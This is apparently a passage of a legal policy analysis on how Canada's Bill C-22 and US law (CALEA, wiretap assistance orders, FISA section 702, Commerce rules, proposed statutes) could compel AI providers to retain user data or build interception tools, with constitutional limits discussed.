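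American politicians may also object, as they did to Britain's order to Apple. Senator Ron Wyden wrote to two senior Trump administration officials that the bill "threatens to weaponize American technology infrastructure" by forcing American companies to help with surveillance in secret, The Record reported. An order to an AI provider would raise the same problem, since a tool built for Canadian police might work on every user's account.

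The security objection is older than the bill. Salt Typhoon's hackers reached the interception systems of American carriers, and C-22 would create similar systems at companies that have never had them. Progress in AI makes this more worrying because software that can search quickly for flaws makes it easier to attack many companies' access tools at once, including those of smaller companies with few security staff. Defenders can use the same software to find the flaws first. But the bill's secrecy rules could stop a company from telling outside testers what it had built, so attackers might examine an access tool more thoroughly than independent researchers could. A retention mandate would add to the damage from a successful attack, because the hackers could steal records the company would otherwise have deleted.

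### What the Senate changed

The Senate's national security committee voted on 19 amendments over two days in late November and approved 11. According to Geist (2026), in *Doubling Down on Metadata*, the government supported eight of them. The other three passed over the objections of the bill's sponsor, Senator Baltej Dhillon:

| Amendment | Committee vote | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity and proportionality | 10 to 2 | Cabinet or the minister must be satisfied that every duty they impose is necessary and proportionate |
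| Systemic vulnerability | 8 to 5 | A company no longer has to base the risk on recognised international standards, and the definition also covers altering data |
| Annual report | 7 to 6 | The government must report on the use of subscriber information orders |

The amendment on necessity would matter most to AI providers. Under the Commons text, the minister must consider cost, feasibility, privacy and cybersecurity, but does not have to conclude that an order is necessary. With the amendment, a chatbot company could argue that it should not have to build a tool to copy chats live when police can already obtain saved ones. The new definition of systemic vulnerability would also help, since standards for attacks on AI systems are less developed than those for encryption. But the definition still does not cover risks that affect only people under a warrant or similar order.

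The committee refused to limit retention to metadata that companies already collect. Officials said this limit "would undermine one of the key goals of the legislation" and gave cell tower signalling as an example of what they wanted companies to keep. Senator Colin Deacon asked the committee to reconsider, but the motion failed on a 6–6 tie. Richard Burchill, an assistant commissioner of the RCMP, told senators that metadata passes through every provider's systems. He said that a company claiming that collecting it did not fit its business model "becomes problematic with what we're trying to accomplish with ..."

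An AI provider that logs nothing about its business customers' requests therefore could not use its business model as a defence. The exchange also undermines the claim in the government's backgrounder that Part 2 "focuses solely" on making companies able to comply with existing legal orders. A company that holds no record has nothing to hand over, so it is not failing to comply. Senator Pierre Dalphond told the committee more frankly that retaining data was "the whole purpose of this legislation".

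On 3 December Senator Yuen Pau Woo made a last attempt to protect encryption, proposing an amendment that would have barred the government from using Part 2 to make a company decrypt anything or weaken, bypass or remove any electronic protection. The amendment would have answered the question about sealed processing, because the government could not have ordered a provider to replace the design with one it could see into. Senator Tony Dean argued that the amendment would erode a framework police had long sought, and also that it was unnecessary because the bill did not touch end-to-end encryption. Senator Paula Simons objected that the amendment could not both erode the framework and be unnecessary, but Dean said he believed it could.

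Dalphond defended the existing clause as modelled on CALEA, and asked why Canada should demand less of Meta, Google, Apple, Microsoft and Signal than the United States did. Geist (2026) answered in *I Obviously Believe It Can* that CALEA excludes electronic messaging. Geist is right, so C-22 applies CALEA's decryption wording to companies that Congress deliberately left out.

The Senate rejected Woo's amendment by 49 votes to 13, with seven abstentions. It then passed the bill by 58 votes to 6, with three abstentions.

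### What the text permits and what the government plans

The Commons must now decide whether to accept the Senate's amendments, and both houses must agree on one text before the bill can become law. The government opposed the rule on necessity and proportionality in committee and has the majority to reject it. Geist argues that if the government rejects the rule, it should say which duties it wants to impose without being able to show that they are necessary and proportionate.

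No minister has announced a plan to impose duties on AI providers, although the bill would allow it.

| Question | What the bill permits | What the government has said |
|---|---|---|
| Which companies can be core providers? | Any class of electronic service provider, including AI providers | Telecommunications, satellite and social media companies |
| Can the minister give an order to one AI provider? | Yes, with the Intelligence Commissioner's approval | It wants to be able to expand to other platforms as technology develops |
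| Can a company have to keep metadata it does not now collect? | Yes, for up to six months | This is a key goal |
| Can a company have to keep users' questions? | No | It does not want content retained |
| Can a company have to build a tool for copying new chats? | Yes, unless the tool creates a systemic vulnerability | It has announced no plan to require this of AI providers |

The government's stated plans do not bind later ministers. Cabinet could add AI providers to the list of core providers by regulation, without another vote in Parliament, though the regulation would be public. The minister could issue an order to a single AI provider without a regulation, and the company might not be allowed to mention it. Part 2 takes effect on a date that cabinet chooses, and the minister could begin the process of issuing such an order from that day.

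## Legal routes to an interception or retention mandate on AI providers in the United States

An interception or retention mandate on AI providers in the United States would have to come from the FCC, from judges in individual cases, from foreign intelligence law, from the Commerce Department's powers over foreign trade, or from Congress. If Canada's Bill C-22 becomes law, a minister there will be able to start the process of ordering an AI company to keep metadata or build an interception tool, but no American official has an equivalent power.

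### An FCC order under CALEA

CALEA's substantial replacement provision lets the FCC extend the law to a new type of company without a vote in Congress, except for the part of its business that counts as an information service. In 2005 the FCC read the provision's three conditions (switching or transmission, replacement of local telephone service, and the public interest) broadly enough to cover broadband and interconnected internet calling. The same reading gives different results for different AI products.

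| Question | Text chatbot | Chatbot with a telephone number | Assistant that places calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the AI company switch or transmit communications? | No, its servers are the destination | No, a carrier connects the call | Arguably, if its software sets up calls |
| Does it replace part of a subscriber's telephone service? | Probably not | No, the caller is using a telephone | Yes, for outgoing calls |
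| Does the exemption apply? | Yes | Yes | To the AI's processing, but perhaps not to the calls |
| Can police get readable content from a company CALEA already covers? | No | Yes, from the caller's telephone company | Only if they can tell which calls are the suspect's |

**A text chatbot.** The best argument for coverage starts with the FCC's definition of switching, which includes equipment with "addressing and intelligence functions". But the FCC was describing equipment that directs communications to their intended destinations, and when the drug suspect types a question about customs checks, the chatbot company's servers are the destination.

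The government has a slightly stronger argument under the replacement condition. The FCC asks whether a service takes over a significant function of one subscriber's telephone, and people now type questions to chatbots that they used to ask libraries, airlines and helplines by phone. But a chatbot replaces the person who answered those calls, not the telephone company that connected them, and its user still needs an internet connection, which CALEA already covers.

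Even a chatbot that met every condition would fall within the exemption. CALEA's definition of an information service includes generating, transforming and storing information "via telecommunications", which closely describes a chatbot. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, argues in *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* that AI is the "quintessential" information service under the almost identical definition in the Communications Act.

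Public Knowledge also argues that an AI service may not be an information service under the Communications Act. Courts now class broadband itself as an information service, so an AI service no longer reaches its users "via telecommunications." The group concludes that the FCC has even less authority over AI. Under CALEA, the same argument would help the government, because a chatbot company that did not provide an information service would lose its exemption. It would probably fail, though, because the 2005 order treats the broadband connection as telecommunications for CALEA's purposes. Even without the exemption, CALEA would cover a chatbot company only if it met the definition of a carrier.

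OpenAI launched a telephone number for ChatGPT in December 2024. If a suspect calls it from a mobile phone, the law already requires the mobile company to be able to tap the call, so police with a wiretap order can hear both the questions and the answers. Like a bank with an automated telephone line, OpenAI answers calls but does not connect them.

**An assistant that places calls.** Suppose the suspect tells an AI assistant to phone a shipping agent and ask about a parcel. The government's case is much stronger here because the 2005 order covers calling companies that own no lines, even if another company connects their calls to the telephone network. Police would also need the AI company's help. The call starts on the company's servers, so a tap on the suspect's own phone would miss it. If thousands of users share the assistant's outgoing numbers, only the AI company knows who asked for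 each call. The FCC gave a similar reason in 2005 for covering internet calling companies as well as the broadband companies that carry their packets.

The current rule probably still excludes this assistant. It covers a service only if users can both call ordinary telephones and receive calls from them, and this assistant only calls out. It also requires live two-way voice, and the suspect may have typed the instruction without ever speaking to the shipping agent. If the company added incoming calls and let users join the conversation, its product would be hard to distinguish from an internet calling service. The 2005 order covers all voice communications on such a service, including those that never reach the telephone network. The FCC could then argue that CALEA also covers the user's spoken conversations with the assistant, though the company would reply that the assistant's answers are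 an exempt information service.

Courts would review any new order more strictly than the D.C. Circuit reviewed the 2005 order. That court deferred to the FCC under *Chevron*, which the Supreme Court overruled in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide the best meaning of a statute for themselves, as the Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* explains. The Supreme Court said its decision did not by itself undo earlier rulings based on *Chevron*. Broadband and internet calling companies therefore remain covered, but no earlier ruling would protect an order about AI.

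The FCC's one good reply would be that *Loper Bright* still lets Congress expressly give an agency discretion, and that the substantial replacement provision depends on what "the Commission finds". Sentelle treated the provision as an express delegation in 2006. A court might therefore leave the FCC some room to decide whether a service replaces telephone service and whether covering it is in the public interest. It would be less likely to defer on the meaning of "switching" or "information services", the terms that protect a text chatbot.

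A recent broadband case shows how judges read such terms when they don't defer to the agency. In 2024 the FCC classed broadband as a telecommunications service under the Communications Act so that it could stop companies from blocking or slowing websites. The Sixth Circuit set that order aside in *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), holding that broadband companies offer only an information service because they give customers the capability to acquire, store and use data. A chatbot fits that description more easily than an internet connection does. When the court suspended the order earlier in the case, it also found that the order probably raised a "major question", on which an agency needs clear authority from Congress. An AI company could make the same objection to wiretap rules for a product that hundreds of millions of people use.

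The ruling does not end CALEA's coverage of broadband, because it concerned a statute that, unlike CALEA, has no replacement provision. But the 2006 challengers would have a better chance today. Judge Edwards, dissenting from Sentelle's opinion, accused the FCC of "administrative amendment of the statute", and judges who do not have to defer to the agency will find that objection easier to accept.

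The FCC has recently been reading CALEA more narrowly. When it withdrew its Salt Typhoon ruling in November 2025, it took interception to mean only the capture of live communications. On that view, even an order that successfully extended CALEA to AI providers would only require them to be able to copy live chats, not to keep anything.

The FCC's interest in AI has so far been in disclosure rather than interception. In December 2025 its chairman, Brendan Carr, announced proceedings on a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, according to Roy (2025), in *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*. President Trump had directed the agency to look into such a standard. Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* reports that state attorneys general objected to the FCC's claim of authority. They wrote that it could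 not plausibly regulate state oversight of software's decisions "unless it was prepared to regulate the entire economy". According to a filing published by the California Attorney General, AI also runs smart devices, ranks search results and helps doctors. A disclosure standard would not require AI providers to make communications available for interception, and it would rest on a different statute from CALEA.

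### Orders in individual investigations

A judge can already order an AI provider to help with a single wiretap, because the wiretap statute's assistance clause covers any "other person" and has no exemption for information services. Where no statute settles whether a provider must help, prosecutors can ask a court for an order under the All Writs Act.

The government's most useful precedent is *The Company v. United States* (2003), in which the FBI had obtained orders to listen to conversations inside a car through its emergency assistance system, which could open a line to the company that ran the service. The Ninth Circuit agreed that the company was an "other person" who could be required to help, because it served the target and was uniquely placed to assist. But the court still ruled against the FBI, because the statute requires a tap to cause "a minimum of interference" with the service,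 and this one stopped the customer from using the emergency system. Copying a chatbot user's questions would not stop the chatbot from working, so an AI provider would probably have the same duty to help but be unable to use this defence.

Most AI providers would also find it harder than Apple did in 2016 to show an unreasonable burden, because they would not have to defeat their own security. They already receive users' questions in readable form, store them and run software that flags dangerous ones. Copying one account's chats would take little extra work, and the providers' own models could help write the code.

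The best argument against this route is that it covers only help with a particular case. A provider that runs its model inside sealed hardware could argue that an order requires it to redesign its product, and the Apple cases left open whether a court can require that. Facebook may have won its secret 2018 ruling on similar grounds.

A small company may have to comply with a demand before the courts settle whether it is lawful. In 2013 the FBI demanded the encryption keys of Lavabit, an email service whose customers reportedly included Edward Snowden. The judge held Lavabit in contempt and fined it $5,000 a day until its owner handed over the keys. The owner then closed the service. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding in 2014 without deciding whether the law allowed the demand, because Lavabit had not properly raised its main arguments in the lower court.

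Assistance orders can't produce a retention mandate, because each one concerns a particular target. Jackie O'Neil, whom Pfefferkorn quotes, wrote about location warrants that police are "at the mercy of large private companies" if they cannot compel those companies to retain or organise their data. Assistance orders could gradually produce an interception capability, though, because a company that received them every month would build a copying tool once and reuse it. No wiretap order against an AI company appears to have become public, but courts normally seal such orders, so the lack of a public example is weak evidence that none exists.

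### Foreign intelligence directives under section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let American intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The Attorney General and the director of national intelligence certified the procedures, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court could approve them for up to a year. The government then sent directives to companies. The court could hold a company in contempt if it disobeyed an order to comply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026).

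A section 702 directive required a company to supply the information, facilities and assistance the government needed. Agencies could add targets without returning to the court, so a company that regularly received directives needed a standing system to carry them out. This made section 702 closer to a capability mandate than an ordinary wiretap order is, although the law did not require companies to build anything before they received a directive.

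Section 702's original definition of a provider covered telephone carriers, both types of provider in the Stored Communications Act, and any other communication service provider with access to communications. If a chatbot company is a provider under the Stored Communications Act, as Pfefferkorn argues, then it was already covered by section 702's original definition.

In April 2024 the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act extended Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to "any other service provider who has access to equipment" that is or may be used to transmit or store communications. It excluded places such as hotels, homes and restaurants. Congress was responding to a surveillance court ruling that Section 702 did not cover a certain company, reportedly a data centre. The Justice Department promised to apply the new wording only to that type of company, but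 the law does not contain that limit. CyberScoop reports that critics think the change could dramatically expand surveillance.

The 2024 wording removes an AI provider's easiest defence, that it provides neither of the services in the Stored Communications Act. The wording covers service providers with access to equipment that may store communications, including data centres that rent computers to AI providers. An AI provider's best remaining argument is that a question typed to its own machine is not a communication. This argument is weak because American courts have long treated data sent to a website as an electronic communication.

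The stronger limits concern whom the agencies may target and for what purpose. They could not use section 702 against the drug suspect in the United States, because the target must be a foreigner believed to be abroad and the purpose must be foreign intelligence. They might be able to target the suspect's supplier overseas. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 act changed the definition of foreign intelligence information to include the international trade in drugs that cause overdose deaths.

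Section 702 is controversial mainly because it captures messages that Americans exchange with foreign targets. A target's conversation with a chatbot usually doesn't involve an American, so collecting it would raise this problem less often than collecting email does. But chats would reveal more about what the target was thinking, and they could expose Americans whose messages the target had pasted in.

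Congress has since let Section 702 lapse. It was due to expire on 20 April 2026, and *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* (2026) describes a short extension to 30 April. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the House passed a three-year renewal on 29 April, but the Senate declined to take it up and Congress agreed on a further 45 days instead. Democratic support then collapsed because President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist housing official, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily, and the law expired on 12 June. A month later lawmakers seemed in no hurry to revive it, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026).

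Collection has continued because the surveillance court approved a year of it in March 2026, and the transition rules keep existing directives in force until they expire. Those rules also preserve the companies' protection from lawsuits and the court's power to compel them to comply. It is less clear whether agencies could now send a first directive to an AI company that had never received one. The authority runs out on 17 March 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Such orders can also require companies to help, so the government could still compel AI providers, but for far fewer targets.

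The pending bills differ on the provider definition. One House bill would renew section 702 unchanged. A bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Mike Lee would narrow the definition and require a warrant to search the collected data for information about Americans. The U.S. Senate's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026) would repeal the 2024 expansion and have the surveillance court supervise the government's demands for technical assistance, which would matter to an AI provider facing a demand to change its systems.

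Sledge reported that in November senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were pressing for renewal before the new Congress arrives, while Senator Ron Wyden opposed it without major reforms. AI companies publish the number of intelligence demands they receive in broad ranges, which do not show whether any company has received a section 702 directive.

### Customer-identity rules, export controls and early access to models

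The Commerce Department has come closest to proposing an American retention mandate for computing companies. In January 2021 President Trump ordered it to write rules requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, so that investigators could trace hackers who rent American servers. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets presidents restrict foreign transactions during a declared emergency. President Biden later added a duty to report foreigners who train powerful AI models, and the department published a proposed rule in January 2024.

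Under the proposal, a cloud company would check whether each customer was foreign. It would collect a foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and keep the records for two years after the account was last used or closed. This would be a retention mandate like those for telephone companies, because it would cover customers whom nobody suspects. The company would not have to keep what customers typed or stored.

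The rule would cover an AI provider if its product supplies processing, storage or networks on which customers can run software that is "not predefined". A chatbot that only answers questions wouldn't qualify, because the provider chooses the software. But some AI services now let users write programs and run them on the provider's computers, and their providers would have a harder time claiming that the software was predefined. A company that rents out servers for training models would be covered.

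AI providers would have a good statutory objection, because the emergency powers act bars the president from regulating the exchange of "information or informational materials", even indirectly. Federal judges relied partly on that limit in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. A chatbot's answer looks much more like informational material than a rented server does. The proposal had not become a final rule when Biden left office in January 2025. Trump then revoked Biden's order on AI, including its provision on training reports, but not his own 2021 order.

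Export controls, which govern who may receive sensitive technology, give the department a different kind of leverage. The government can attach conditions to a licence, including record-keeping. In June 2026 the department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The government could use the same leverage to ask a company to check users' identities or keep their chats for a time. Anthropic already keeps chats with its strongest models for 30 days.

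The framework for government access to models before release is less suited to surveillance. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days with a leading model before the public can use it. Testing at that stage produces no customer records because the model has no customers yet. A condition that continued after release could give the government access to such records. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot check whether the government has asked for such a condition.

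The Stored Communications Act, if it covers AI providers, would also limit such conditions. It generally forbids providers to give users' chats or account records to the government voluntarily, so a company could not simply agree to hand them over in exchange for permission to release a model. But the Act does not forbid a company to keep records. The government could ask for retention as a condition of release, and police could later obtain the records with a warrant. This would achieve much of what a retention statute would, without a vote in Congress.

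### A new statute

Congress could settle the questions about definitions with a short amendment removing AI services from CALEA's exemption and adding their providers to the companies the law covers. It could also require AI providers to keep specified records. The frontier AI proposals before Congress at the start of December 2026 focus instead on what models can do. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of powerful models and let the government block dangerous ones. None of these measures would require AI providers to keep users' chats or help police intercept them.

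The SAFE AI Act's most relevant provision would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Evaluators who investigate misuse may need to see real conversations, which may lead companies to keep more of them. Limits on what evaluators can take from the companies, and on whether they can pass it to police, would matter more to users' privacy than the licensing rules.

Congress may also clarify the law on stored chats. The Durbin and Lee bill would extend the Electronic Communications Privacy Act to certain additional service providers, according to *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities*. If these included AI companies, it would be clearer that the warrant rule protects their users and that police can order the companies to preserve data. The bill would then impose a disclosure duty with safeguards, not an interception or retention mandate.

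A law that made AI providers keep account details and times of use would probably survive a Fourth Amendment challenge. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld rules that made banks keep copies of customers' cheques and other records, reasoning that a bank does not carry out an illegal search by keeping records that the government can obtain only through existing legal process. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, but it left in place hotels' duty to keep the registers. A retention mandate would therefore be safest if police still needed a court's approval to see the records.

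A duty to keep the conversations themselves would be much harder to defend. The banking rules covered transactions to which the bank was a party, and the government could argue that an AI provider is also a party to its users' chats. Users would respond with the comparison to a personal journal in *Chatrie*. They could also argue that a law forcing a company to keep what its customers have deleted makes the company the government's agent. Courts might then treat the storage itself as a search, even before any officer asked for the data.

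A retention mandate on AI providers could be challenged on free speech grounds. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask in writing before the post office would deliver foreign communist propaganda, because the requirement would deter them from reading it. A user who had to identify themselves before asking a chatbot about politics or illness could make a similar argument. But in 2025 the Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check visitors' ages, so a law can burden anonymous reading and still be constitutional. Courts would be most likely to uphold a mandate to keep a narrow record of account details, and least likely to uphold one to keep a searchable archive of everyone's questions.

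**Capability mandates and free speech.** Apple argued in 2016 that forcing it to write software was compelled speech, and the FBI withdrew before any court ruled on the point. An AI provider could raise the same objection to a law requiring it to build an interception tool. The objection would be weaker if the law described only the result, as CALEA does for telephone companies, and let the company choose the design. It would be strongest if the law also controlled what the model told its users, for example by requiring a chatbot to keep a suspect talking while police listened.
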